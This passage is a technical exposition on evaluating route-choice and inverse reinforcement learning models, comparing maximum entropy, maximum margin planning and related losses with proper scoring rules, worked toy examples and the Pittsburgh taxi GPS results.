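The maximum entropy solution has a special connection with this score. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) give a simple proof for the case where only averages, such as feature counts, are known, in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. They credit the underlying result to Topsøe in 1979.

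In a MaxEnt model, the logarithm of a path's probability is a weighted sum of the path's features minus ln Z. The model's expected score therefore depends only on the average features of the trips. Every distribution of trips whose average features match the model's own gives the same expected score, which is minus the model's entropy.

If drivers follow the MaxEnt distribution, any other forecast scores lower than the MaxEnt forecast, because the score is strictly proper. The other forecast's worst case is at least as bad as this lower score, so no other forecast has as good a worst case as the MaxEnt forecast.

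In the earlier example with an average of three highway miles, the maximum entropy forecast gives each route a probability of one third. It scores −1.099 whether every driver takes route 2, half take route 1 and half take route 3, or a third take each route. A forecast that gives routes 1 and 3 a probability of one half each scores −0.693 if drivers split that way and minus infinity if everyone takes route 2.

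Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, his doctoral thesis, relies on the same guarantee. In their 2010 paper on the causal version, Ziebart and colleagues assume a known distribution for the chance events and feature averages that some behaviour can actually achieve. (The formula in that paper lacks the minus sign that would make it a loss. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, print it with the sign.)

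The guarantee is a lower bound, which can be low. In the highway example, it is no better than a blind guess because highway mileage alone is weak evidence of which route people take. More informative features raise the bound by ruling out more distributions.

It also applies only if the new trips' average features match the model's. The ten held-out trips have an average cost of 10.6, while the model's expected cost is 10.365. That difference of 0.235 equals the gap between the model's expected score of −0.714 and its actual score of −0.949. Averages from a finite sample are always slightly off. Ziebart and colleagues note that the error bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, and that allowing for the error amounts to adding a penalty on large weights.

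The guarantee also doesn't make MaxEnt the best model for every purpose, since the best model depends on the loss. *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) proves a parallel result for the Brier score, which uses squared errors. The best model under that score gives some actions a probability of exactly zero.

Mai and colleagues generalise the log-loss to allow for overlap between paths. If three paths are equally good and two of them are nearly identical, they think the probabilities should approach one half for the separate path and one quarter for each of the others. MaxEnt gives each path one third. The action-based model gives the split that Mai and colleagues favour, but Ziebart and colleagues saw that split as a defect.

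We can settle this kind of dispute with held-out trips. If drivers split one half, one quarter and one quarter, the MaxEnt forecast gets its guaranteed −1.099, but the correct forecast gets −1.040.

Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy. They point out that preparing for the worst case has its own problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A researcher who knows more about drivers than the feature averages has little reason to guard against distributions that this knowledge makes implausible.

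### When an observed path has zero probability

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if the model gives even one held-out path a probability of zero, the average log probability is minus infinity too, however well the model predicts the others. MaxEnt gives every allowed path a positive probability, but a held-out path outside the allowed set still gets zero.

GPS error is one way a model can get an infinite penalty for ordinary driving. If the software puts a car on the wrong one of two parallel streets, the reconstructed path may contain a turn that doesn't exist in the network, and the model gives that path zero probability.

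Another source is a short list of candidate routes, used in models that *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) calls path-based. In *Experiments on route choice set generation using a large GPS trajectory set*, Yao and Bekhor (2020) tested several ways of generating these lists on 6,000 trips in Tel Aviv. They counted a trip as covered if a listed route shared 80% of it, and the best coverage they report is 97%. The lists therefore missed at least 3% of real trips, and would miss more if the match had to be exact.

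Some modellers want certain paths to have zero probability. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) limits travel time, as for a courier with a deadline. In a toy network with a limit of 2.5 hours, two paths that had positive probabilities in the ordinary model drop to zero. *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) also allows zeros, so it need not spread probability over every physically possible route. Its fitting method, applied to GPS traces from Copenhagen, does not maximise a likelihood. Lee and colleagues complain that the exponential formula often gives too much probability to actions no expert would take, especially when many actions are available.

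If the record is right, the infinite penalty is fair in a strict sense, because the model gave zero probability to something that happened. But a courier arriving one minute late hardly makes the model worthless, and if the record is wrong, the penalty doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which mixes the model with a broad background distribution:

smoothed probability = (1 − ε) × model probability + ε × background probability

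*A hybrid gravity and route choice model to assess vector traffic* (2019) similarly reserves a small probability for drivers who take a route outside its list. Smoothing with ε at 1% lowers a path's log probability by at most about 0.01 nats, and it gives a finite score to any path the model had assigned zero probability.

That score depends heavily on ε, though. For example, one model allows only routes 1 and 2, with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Mixing in a uniform distribution over all three routes gives it a score on the ten trips of −1.383 with ε at 0.1%, −1.155 at 1% and −0.949 at 10%. The researcher should therefore choose ε before looking at the test trips, and apply the same procedure to every model.

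For GPS problems, it is better to model the fault itself. *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations* (2022) handles traces that skip some roads by summing the probabilities of all the paths that could fill the gap. In the example, if a trace reaches J and then goes blank until B, the driver took route 1 or route 2, which have a combined probability of 0.965, so the trip scores −0.036. This score is very good because the trace leaves little to predict, which is why models again have to be compared on the same traces. The same method could handle misplaced readings by summing the probabilities of the possible true paths, each weighted by the chance that it would produce the recorded trace.

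Dropping the worst trips from the average makes the score improper, though Gneiting and Raftery cite forecasters who considered it. If we drop the worst of the ten trips for each model, the true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 score −0.742, while the model that wrongly rules out route 3 scores better, at −0.647.

### Proper scores that stay finite

The Brier score is always finite, so it needs no smoothing. Written as a loss, it is the sum over all paths of (outcome − probability)², where the outcome is 1 for the path taken and 0 for the rest. It is strictly proper and lies between 0 and 2. A model's expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, whereas under the log score the excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

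The Brier loss includes the sum of squared probabilities over all paths. For a MaxEnt model, this sum equals the partition function Z computed with all rewards doubled, divided by the square of the ordinary Z, so one extra backward pass is enough to compute it without enumerating every path.

This loss barely distinguishes between small probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a million. On a large network, where even the most likely path may have a probability of a few per cent, nearly every model has a loss close to 1.

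The energy score accounts for how far apart paths are. As a loss, it is the average distance between the observed path and a path drawn from the model, minus half the average distance between two paths drawn from the model. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is strictly proper with ordinary straight-line distance, and that other distances give proper scores too.

A convenient distance between two routes is the number of miles that are on only one of them. Routes 1 and 2 share three miles, so they are 7 miles apart, while route 3 is 12 miles from route 1 and 11 from route 2. With this distance, the energy loss is a sum of Brier losses, one for each stretch of road, weighted by length. It tests the predicted probability that a driver uses each road, but not the probability that a driver uses particular roads together.

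The table gives all the scores for the ten trips. Higher is better for the hit rate and log-likelihood, and lower is better for the two losses.

| Forecast | Hit rate | Log-likelihood | Brier loss | Energy loss (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 60% | −0.898 | 0.540 | 2.31 |
| MaxEnt, original costs | 60% | −0.949 | 0.557 | 2.39 |
| Routes 1 and 2 only | 60% | −∞ | 0.568 | 2.46 |
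| Uniform guess | 33% | −1.099 | 0.667 | 3.03 |
| MaxEnt, costs × 5 | 60% | −3.007 | 0.791 | 3.27 |
| Certain of route 1 | 60% | −∞ | 0.800 | 3.30 |

The model that rules out route 3 does worse than a uniform guess on log-likelihood but much better on the other two proper scores. Strictly proper scores guarantee only that the true distribution ranks first, so they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out.

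The choice between them depends partly on whether near misses deserve credit. Gneiting and Raftery cite Bernardo's argument that only the probability of what happened should count. They also cite his proof that, under certain conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score with this property. Atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that reward a forecast for being close. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* sides with Bernardo, and objects that a common distance-based score favours outcomes near the middle of the forecast even if the forecast gave them almost no probability.

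For routes, giving some credit for closeness seems reasonable, since a driver who leaves the predicted route for one block has mostly done what the model predicted. The energy loss also works for a model that returns a single path, where it is the number of miles the predicted and actual routes don't share.

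## What a margin method predicts and how it can be scored

A margin method returns one path per trip and no probabilities, so most of the scores in the last section don't apply to it. The standard example for routes is maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed in *Maximum Margin Planning* for outdoor robots. Designers of these robots can easily demonstrate a good path but struggle to quantify how strongly the robot should avoid grass or a slope.

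### Making the demonstrated path win by a gap

The method looks for weights under which each demonstrated path costs less than every alternative, by a gap that grows with their disagreement:

cost(alternative) ≥ cost(demonstrated path) + disagreement between the two

The researcher chooses the measure of disagreement. Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the places that the planner visits but the teacher did not, and report somewhat better results with a smoothed count that penalizes nearby paths less. For the three routes from A to B, let the disagreement be the distance used in the energy loss, which is the number of miles that are on only one of the two routes. If a driver takes route 1, the cost of route 2 must be at least 7 higher than that of route 1, and the cost of route 3 at least 12 higher.

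Costs of 10, 11 and 13 make route 1 the cheapest but miss both gaps, by 6 for route 2 and by 9 for route 3. The method tolerates this at a price. A trip's shortfall is the largest amount by which any alternative misses its gap, which is 9 here:

shortfall = cost(demonstrated path) − min over all paths of [cost(path) − disagreement(path)]

The demonstrated path is itself one of the paths in the minimum and has no disagreement, so the shortfall is never negative. Training minimises the average shortfall, or the average squared shortfall, plus a regulariser:

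average of shortfall (or shortfall²) + (λ/2) × sum of squared weights

The regulariser favours small weights, with its strength set by λ, and together with the gap it narrows the many answers that fit to one. Weights of zero no longer fit perfectly, because they leave a shortfall of 12. If every driver takes route 1, the smallest non-negative weights that meet both gaps are 3.5 per street mile and 0 for highway miles and turns, which give costs of 3.5, 10.5 and 17.5. In practice, highway miles would get a small minimum cost, because a search algorithm such as A* needs strictly positive costs.

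In each training step, a planner first finds the path that minimises cost minus disagreement. With the original weights this is route 3, at 13 − 12 = 1. Route 3 has six fewer highway miles than route 1, four more street miles and one more turn, so the step lowers the weight on highway miles and raises the weights on street miles and turns. Maximum margin planning needs only an ordinary planner because it compares the observed feature counts with those of a single path, whereas MaxEnt compares them with the model's average over all paths. Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues explain in their overview *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)* that the approach can learn costs for any planner that minimises a cost over paths, such as A* or Dijkstra's algorithm.

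After training, the planner runs without the disagreement term and finds the path with the lowest cost. The method therefore outputs a cost for every stretch of the map and a single path. In one of the 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues drew one example path along a road on a satellite image, and the learned costs made the planner follow roads in a different part of the image. When they drew an example path that kept to the trees instead, the planner's path also kept to the trees.

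### Why no likelihood follows

A researcher could treat the plan as a distribution that gives route 1 a probability of 1. Four of the ten held-out drivers took another route, so the distribution's log probability score is minus infinity. Ziebart and colleagues say maximum margin planning cannot compute a path's probability, and they report no log probability for it in their taxi results.

The size of the differences in cost depends on the required gaps and the regulariser, although these differences look more promising because route 2 has only a slightly higher cost than route 1 and route 3 has a much higher one. Suppose the researcher measures disagreement in kilometres instead of miles, which multiplies every required gap by 1.61. If training penalises the squared shortfall, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, the learned weights are also multiplied by exactly 1.61, because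 this multiplies every term of the objective by 1.61². The lowest-cost path stays the same, but exponentiating the costs would give different probabilities even though the drivers' behaviour has not changed.

How consistently drivers choose a route may have no effect on the costs at all. Suppose many people drive from A to B, the model can set each route's cost freely, and training minimises the average shortfall with no regulariser. As long as every route has some drivers, the best costs are as follows, measured from the cheapest route:

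| Drivers' choices | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half take route 1 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| More than half take route 2 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| More than half take route 3 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| No route has more than half | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The method learns the same costs whether 51% or 99% of drivers take route 1. Widening route 1's lead reduces the shortfall for drivers who took it and increases it for the others. While route 1 has the majority, a wider lead lowers the average shortfall until the lead reaches the required gaps. Beyond them, the majority has no shortfall left to reduce, so widening the lead further only raises the average. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) gives the equivalent result for two classes with a required gap of 1, where the best score is exactly 1 for every probability between one half and one.

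### Path overlap and 90% matches

Ziebart and colleagues scored single-path predictions in two ways. Path overlap is the share of a real route's distance that the predicted route also covers, averaged over trips. The 90% match rate is the share of trips with at least 90% overlap.

Suppose a model predicts route 1 for the ten held-out trips from A to B. The overlap is 100% for the six drivers who took route 1. Route 2 shares three of its six miles with route 1, so the overlap is 50% for the three drivers who took it. The overlap is zero for the one driver who took route 3.

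| Predicted route | Average overlap | 90% match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

Both measures work for any model that can output a path, so they allow a direct comparison between margin methods and MaxEnt. However, this comparison ignores the MaxEnt model's probabilities. As a result, both measures, like the hit rate, do not change when the reward is rescaled.

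Overlap gives partial credit for near misses but doesn't measure how far the prediction strays. If a real route is ten miles long and the predicted route replaces one of those miles with a five-mile detour, the overlap is still 90%. The 90% threshold also allows longer misses on longer trips. A prediction that misses a quarter of a mile of a two-mile trip fails, while one that misses 1.9 miles of a twenty-mile trip passes.

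The most probable path isn't always the best prediction under these measures. Suppose 30% of drivers take route 1, 30% take route 2 and 40% take route 3. Predicting route 3 gives an average overlap of 40%, while predicting route 1 gives 45% because half of route 1 overlaps with route 2. Ziebart and colleagues scored the MaxEnt model on its most likely path, which may put it at a slight disadvantage on overlap.

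### Fitting a scale afterwards

Nothing prevents a researcher from turning margin costs into probabilities after training:

P(path) = exp(−s × cost(path)) / Z(s)

The researcher can choose the scale s, a single number, by maximising the log-likelihood of trips set aside for this. If a margin method had produced the costs 10, 11 and 13, the scale of about 0.61 from the last section would raise their score on the ten trips from −0.949 to −0.899.

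Because the scale is fitted, the arbitrary choice of cost units does not affect the probabilities. If the costs were five times as large, the best scale would be a fifth as large and the probabilities would be the same. However, fitting the scale requires computing the partition function Z, which the margin method does not need.

A single scale can't correct the relative costs, however. If 60% of drivers take route 1, 30% take route 2 and 10% take route 3, the costs from the first row of the earlier table are 0, 7 and 12. With the best scale, about 0.13, they score −0.907, close to the −0.898 that the true probabilities would score. If routes 2 and 3 swap their shares, route 1 still has the majority, so the learned costs stay the same. The best scale is now about 0.084 and the score falls to −1.014, while the score for the true probabilities is unchanged. Three times as many drivers now take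 route 3 as route 2, but the fitted model gives route 2 a probability of 29% and route 3 only 19%, because no positive scale can reverse their order.

Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, study the same problem in support vector machines, which separate two classes by a margin. They conclude that scores trained on the ordinary shortfall can't be converted into probabilities in any range, even with unlimited data, but scores trained on the squared shortfall can be converted over the whole range from 0 to 1.

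The squared version keeps some information about how consistently people choose. With two routes and a required gap of 1, the best cost difference is 2p − 1, where p is the share of drivers on the more popular route. A share of 60% gives a difference of 0.2, and 90% gives 0.8. But the exponential formula is the wrong way to convert these differences back into shares, because it would need a scale of 2.0 to recover the 60% and 2.7 to recover the 90%.

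On a real road network, the same weights must fit thousands of trips, so the model can't set each route's cost freely. Rescaled margin costs could predict better or worse there than in these small examples. Ziebart and colleagues report no log-likelihood for a rescaled margin model, so their comparison doesn't show which.

### How close the two kinds of loss are

Log-loss and margin losses are related, although their outputs differ. If every required gap is zero, the shortfall becomes the structured perceptron loss, which is the cost of the path taken minus the cost of the lowest-cost path. In *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009) prove that this loss bounds the log-loss of the action-based model, which chooses turn by turn, from both below and above.

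Let J(s) be the lowest cost from state s to the destination. Let Q(s,a) be the cost of action a plus J at the state it leads to. The action-based model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−Q(s,a)), so the log-loss for one action is

Q(s,a) + ln Σ exp(−Q(s,a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available at s. Subtracting J(s) from the first term and adding it back inside the second gives

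[Q(s,a) − J(s)] + ln Σ exp(J(s) − Q(s,a′))

The bracket is the extra cost of taking this action instead of the best one. Summing the brackets along a whole path cancels the values of J at intermediate states and leaves the path's cost minus the lowest possible cost, which is the perceptron loss.

In the remaining sum, the best action contributes exp(0) = 1 and no action contributes more. If at most |A| actions are available at any state, the logarithm lies between 0 and ln|A|. For a path of T actions,

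perceptron loss ≤ log-loss ≤ perceptron loss + T ln|A|

In the network with junction J, route 2 costs 1 more than the cheapest route and involves two choices between two roads. Its log-loss must therefore lie between 1 and 1 + 2 ln 2 = 2.39, and it is 1.36.

A similar bound holds for MaxEnt. Its log-loss is the path's cost plus ln Z, which we can rewrite as

[cost(path) − lowest cost] + ln Σ exp(lowest cost − cost(path′))

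where the sum runs over all allowed paths. With N paths, the logarithm lies between 0 and ln N, so the log-loss exceeds the perceptron loss by at most ln N. For route 2 the limits are 1 and 2.10, and the actual value is 1.35. If loops make the number of paths infinite, this argument gives no upper limit, even when Z is finite.

Ratliff and colleagues used their bound to argue that the action-based log-loss is nearly convex, and so less likely to go badly wrong when fitted. The bound is less useful for judging predictions, because its upper and lower limits are 66 nats apart on a trip of 60 segments with three exits each. The perceptron loss also has a trivial solution. Setting every cost to zero reduces it to zero for any behaviour, while the log-loss is then that of a random guess. The two losses become similar when the differences in cost are large, because the perceptron loss grows with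 the reward scale while the extra term stays within fixed limits.

*Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) places these losses in one family. In each case, the predicted distribution maximizes expected score minus a penalty for being too certain. With no penalty, the prediction is the best path and the matching loss is the perceptron loss. An entropy-based penalty gives the exponential formula and log-loss. Adding the disagreement to the perceptron loss gives the margin loss.

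Blondel and colleagues also show that some losses with a margin produce probabilities. Sparsemax replaces the exponential formula with the distribution closest to the scores in straight-line distance. With the original costs, it gives route 1 a probability of 1, because a lead of 1 is enough for certainty. If we multiply the costs by 0.6, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A drawback of the margin is that different scores can give the same probabilities. They prove that no loss with a margin can combine a proper scoring rule with a reversible conversion from scores to probabilities.

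Softmax-margin training is a more direct compromise. Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, add the disagreement inside the partition function during training:

loss = cost(path taken) + ln Σ exp(disagreement(path) − cost(path))

This loss is convex and is never smaller than either the log-loss or the margin loss. They tested it on finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.84, against 85.46 for log-loss and 85.28 for the margin loss. Both differences are statistically significant but small. In *Training a Log-Linear Parser with Loss Functions via Softmax-Margin*, Auli and Lopez report substantial gains in accuracy from applying the same idea to parsing sentence structure. Neither experiment tests whether the probabilities are right.

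Softmax-margin training generally doesn't produce probabilities that match how often drivers take each route, because the required margin inflates the larger probability. Suppose there are only two routes, with a disagreement of 7 miles between them, and 60% of drivers take the first. Training sets the cost difference to about 6.3, and the ordinary exponential formula then gives the first route a probability of 99.8%. With a disagreement of 1 mile, the probability would still be 68%.

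### When only the plan matters

The case for margin methods is strongest when the user needs a single plan and knows how serious each kind of error is. A robot choosing a route, for example, doesn't need the probabilities of the alternatives. Training can then weight errors directly by how serious they are. The shortfall is always at least as large as the plan's disagreement with the demonstrated path, because the plan scores at least as well as that path under the learned reward. Reducing the shortfall therefore lowers an upper bound on the errors that matter to the user.

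Ratliff and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a planner that learns from one trip after another. If some set of weights meets every required gap and the features are suitably bounded, the total disagreement over n trips is at most

‖w*‖ × √(n(1 + ln n))

where ‖w*‖ is the length of that weight vector. The average disagreement per trip therefore shrinks towards zero, and the limit doesn't depend on the size of the map.

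Their experiments also support learning costs for a planner instead of predicting one move at a time. On terrain scanned by laser from a helicopter, a classifier typically predicted the next move with 70–85% accuracy but produced poor paths. Small errors add up. If they were independent, 85% accuracy per move would give a correct sequence of 20 moves only 4% of the time. Maximum margin planning also had a lower held-out loss than costs learned from regions labelled by hand. But neither comparison included a probabilistic path model.

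The method doesn't assume that the demonstrator is maximising any reward. Ratliff and colleagues describe it as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP [Markov decision process] or reward function". This helps with imitation, but it also means that a good plan is weak evidence about what the demonstrator values.

Varied behaviour is a serious problem for this approach. If one driver takes route 1 and another takes route 2, route 2's cost has to be both 7 higher and 7 lower than route 1's. Whatever the weights, the two shortfalls add up to at least 14. This is Ziebart and colleagues' main objection to margin planning, and they point out that the conflict is common because people are imperfect and the features are incomplete.

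The method can then choose the wrong plan even by its own measure. Suppose 40% of drivers take route 1, 30% take route 2 and 30% take route 3. Route 1 has the lowest expected disagreement, at 5.7 miles, compared with 6.1 for route 2 and 8.1 for route 3. But no route has a majority, so the best margin costs for the three routes are 1, 0 and 5, and the method chooses route 2 because it has the lowest cost.

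Nowak-Vila and colleagues explain when this can happen. They call a loss consistent if minimising it with unlimited data always leads to the best plan. For the margin loss to be consistent, the disagreement must be a distance, and any three paths must have some allowed path that lies between each pair of them. In this example, that path would have to be 4 miles from route 1, 3 from route 2 and 8 from route 3, but no such route exists. If at least half the drivers take one path, minimising the margin loss leads to the best plan as long as the disagreement is a distance.

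That condition is hard to meet when the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, as Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020) note in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*. They propose a corrected margin loss that is always consistent and prove that its excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n with n training examples. The guarantee for models trained on log-loss is only n^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the corrected margin loss. These are worst-case bounds, and the two methods may perform more similarly in practice.

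A probabilistic model can also account for how serious each error is, but only after training, when it chooses the plan. For some measures this is easy. Suppose the error is the number of planned miles that the driver doesn't drive. Each road's expected error is its length times the probability that the driver avoids it, and an ordinary shortest-path search over these values finds the best plan. With the same 40%, 30% and 30% split, the expected errors are 3.3, 3.0 and 3.5 miles, so the best plan is now route 2. The model can use the same probabilities for both measures, whereas a margin method would have to be retrained.

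## The Pittsburgh taxi experiments

Ziebart and colleagues tested MaxEnt on the GPS records of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in two 2008 papers, the maximum entropy paper and the *Cabbie* paper. In 2009 some of the same researchers used the data again to compare more models. Between them, the three papers score learned rewards on whole routes, single turns and destinations.

### Drivers, traces and trips

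Twenty-five Yellow Cab drivers took part for 12 weeks and drove more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. They had driven taxis for between one month and 40 years, with a median of nine years, and all had lived in the area for at least 15 years. Ziebart and colleagues chose taxi drivers because they know the alternatives to a route well. The researchers expected ordinary drivers' routes to be less efficient and so somewhat harder to predict, but their destinations to be much easier to predict because they visit fewer places.

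GPS devices logged each cab's position every 6 to 10 seconds while it was moving. At 30 miles per hour, a cab travels 260 to 440 feet between readings, far enough to turn a corner. The researchers reconstructed the route with a particle filter. This method simulates many cars driving on the road network, with changes of speed like those in the data, and concentrates on the cars that best match the GPS readings.

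The researchers then cut each trace into trips, assuming that a cab had arrived somewhere if it moved very slowly for long enough. This is difficult with taxis, because letting out a passenger may take no longer than waiting at a red light. A missed stop joins two trips into one, so the driver appears to have made a pointless detour. A cab cruising for a fare may have no destination, but the model treats the place where it stops as its destination.

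This produced about 13,000 trips averaging roughly eight miles. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of them for being too noisy, too circular or too short (fewer than ten road segments). This probably removed many wrongly joined trips, along with some real routes that were hard to predict. The models can still be compared because they were all tested on the same remaining trips, but their scores would probably have been lower on the full record.

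### The first study: whole routes

The first study used 7,403 trips for testing, which leaves about 1,850 for training. It described each path by 22 features, which were mileages on different kinds of road and counts of turns. Given the start and destination of a trip, each model predicted the route between them.

The study compared MaxEnt with maximum margin planning, the action-based model and a baseline that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The baseline estimates travel times from each road's speed category and is not fitted to the drivers' data.

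| Model | Average overlap | 90% match | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that MaxEnt's improvement over the other models is statistically significant on all three measures. The fastest-route rule is the most useful baseline for the first two. It covers 72% of the average route, which leaves 28% for the learned models to gain, and MaxEnt gains 6.4 points of that. MaxEnt reaches a 90% match on 730 more of the 7,403 trips than the fastest-route rule does, and margin planning does so on 255 more.

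The overlap scores mostly compare the models' weights. Fastest route, margin planning and MaxEnt all predict the lowest-cost path and differ only in how they define cost. The fourth row uses the action-based model in the same way. That model's most probable path scores slightly worse than its lowest-cost path, which is a symptom of label bias. About 0.4 points of MaxEnt's 1.5-point lead over the action-based model therefore come from how the path is picked, and the rest from better weights.

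The learned costs are easier to interpret in seconds. Ziebart and colleagues set the cost of a mile of interstate to about 55 seconds, the time it takes at 65 miles per hour, and converted the other costs to match. On this scale, every additional road segment adds 1.4 seconds, whatever its length. This penalises routes made up of many short roads, but it also makes the reward depend on how the map divides roads into segments. Converting to seconds keeps the ratios between the weights and drops the reward scale, so these costs are enough to pick a route but not to calculate its probability.

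MaxEnt's lead looks larger in the last column. The difference between −6.85 and −7.91 is 1.06, so the geometric mean probability of the drivers' paths is about e^1.06 ≈ 2.9 times as high under MaxEnt as under the action-based model. It is about 1 in 940 under MaxEnt and 1 in 2,700 under the action-based model. Both are small because a trip of several miles can follow a huge number of slightly different paths.

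The factor of 2.9 assumes natural logarithms, but the first study doesn't specify the base. With base 2, the factor would be 2.1. Natural logarithms are more likely because they fit the second study's figures. In that study, a random guess at each junction has an accuracy of 46.4% and an average log-likelihood of −0.781. If the logarithms are natural, both figures match a mix of 78% junctions with two options and 22% with three.

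### Two doubts about the log probabilities

The first study contradicts itself about which trips it used for the last column of its results table. The text describes the measure as "the average log probability of paths in the training set", but the table's caption says the paths were withheld. Ziebart and colleagues reprinted the numbers in their 2009 review without clarifying which description is correct.

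If these are training scores, they don't strictly measure prediction, but they are probably close to the held-out scores. As a rule of thumb, a model fitted by maximum likelihood has a higher average score on its training data than on new data, by about the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. Here the gap would be 22/1,850, or 0.012 nats. The rule assumes that the trips are independent and the model is roughly correct, and neither assumption quite holds for trips by 25 taxi drivers. But even a gap ten times as large would be only 0.12 nats, and it would affect both models because they use the same features.

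The more serious doubt is whether the two scores refer to the same set of possible paths. Ziebart and colleagues trained MaxEnt on a "smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths", and the reported probabilities presumably add up to one over that class. The action-based model divides probability at each junction among all the available roads, so some of it goes to loops and bad detours that the MaxEnt model never considers.

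How much this could matter depends on the share of probability, c, that an unrestricted MaxEnt model would place inside the class. Restricting the same model to the class multiplies the probability of every path in it by 1/c, which raises the log probability by −ln c. With a share of 90%, the gain is 0.11 nats. A share of about 35% would account for the whole reported gap of 1.06 nats. The study reports neither the share nor the rule for choosing the class, so the restriction could account for the whole gap. It also doesn't report what happened to observed paths outside the class, which would have a probability of zero. A fairer test would restrict both models to the same class and rescale their probabilities.

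Fitting errors are a less likely explanation for MaxEnt's lead. Snoswell and colleagues say the published algorithm only approximates the expected counts, but an inexact gradient would normally keep the weights from reaching the best fit and so worsen MaxEnt's score.

### The second study: the next turn

The second study avoids both problems by scoring single turns from trips that were clearly held out from training. At a junction, every model has to divide its probability among the same few exits, so no model can raise its score by leaving paths out.

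This time Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and tested on 20%. They called the model PROCAB, but it is still MaxEnt with a linear cost. The main change is in the features. Each road segment has its own weight, which captures whatever makes that road better or worse than the general features predict, and some costs vary with the circumstances.

To choose these circumstances, the researchers asked the taxi drivers to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly various factors influenced their routes. Accidents had the highest average rating, at 4.50, and weather had the lowest, at 3.62. Construction, the time of day and sporting events all averaged above 4.2. The model includes accidents, congestion and closures from a Yahoo traffic feed that the researchers collected every 15 minutes. It also has separate weights for different times of day and for weekdays and weekends, so the penalty for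 a mile of interstate can be higher during rush hour.

The test consisted of 55,725 decisions at junctions with more than one option, and the MaxEnt model was given the trip's destination. Including junctions with only one option would have inflated the accuracy scores. Ziebart and colleagues note that such junctions made up 28% of the decisions in one earlier evaluation and 95% in another. If 95% of decisions are forced, a guesser who gets 46.4% of the remaining decisions right has an overall accuracy of 97%.

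The main baselines are Markov models, which predict each turn from what drivers did at the same junction in the past. One kind uses only past cases in which the driver arrived by the same last few roads. If there are none, the better variant uses a shorter history. The other kind uses only cases with a destination in the same square of a grid laid over the map. Both assign some probability to exits no driver has taken before.

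| Model | Accuracy | Log-likelihood per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess, no U-turns | 46.4% | −0.781 |
| Markov, last road only | 85.8% | −0.322 |
| Markov, last two roads | 86.0% | −0.319 |
| Markov, last five roads | 86.2% | −0.321 |
| Markov, destination on a 2 × 2 grid | 85.1% | −0.319 |
| Markov, destination on a 2,000 × 2,000 grid | 59.3% | −0.551 |
| MaxEnt without context | 91.0% | −0.240 |
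| MaxEnt with context | 93.2% | −0.201 |

The study's summary lists 86.2% and −0.319 for the best history-based Markov model. These figures come from two versions of the model, one using the last five roads and the other the last two, though the difference is tiny.

MaxEnt with context has an accuracy of 93.2%, which is less impressive compared with these baselines than with random guessing. A model that uses only the cab's current road, not its destination, is right 85.8% of the time, because taxis mostly make the same choice at a given junction. MaxEnt with context still makes only about half as many errors as the best Markov model. The geometric mean of the probability it assigns to the driver's actual choice is 82%, compared with 73% for the Markov model.

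Part of this gain comes from using the destination, which the history-based models aren't given. But the grid models show that the destination is hard to use without a reward. A finer grid locates it more precisely but leaves fewer past trips to learn from for each square, and with four million squares accuracy falls to 59.3%. MaxEnt uses the exact destination and avoids this problem. It learns a penalty per mile for each kind of road from all the training trips, then uses those penalties to predict the route to any destination, including a new one. This is the strongest evidence in the taxi studies that a learned reward carries over to new situations, at least within one city.

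### Same log-likelihood, different accuracy

In 2009, Ratliff and colleagues used over 55,000 held-out turns to test the action-based model, which the second study had left out. They also tried adding two facts about the trip so far: whether the driver had already used a road, and whether the road led back to a junction the driver had already passed. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy and the log-likelihood per turn.

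| Model | General road features | With a cost for every segment as well |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | 88.8%, −0.319 | 89.9%, −0.294 |
| Action-based with trip history | 90.8%, −0.246 | 91.9%, −0.226 |
| MaxEnt without context | not reported | 91.0%, −0.240 |

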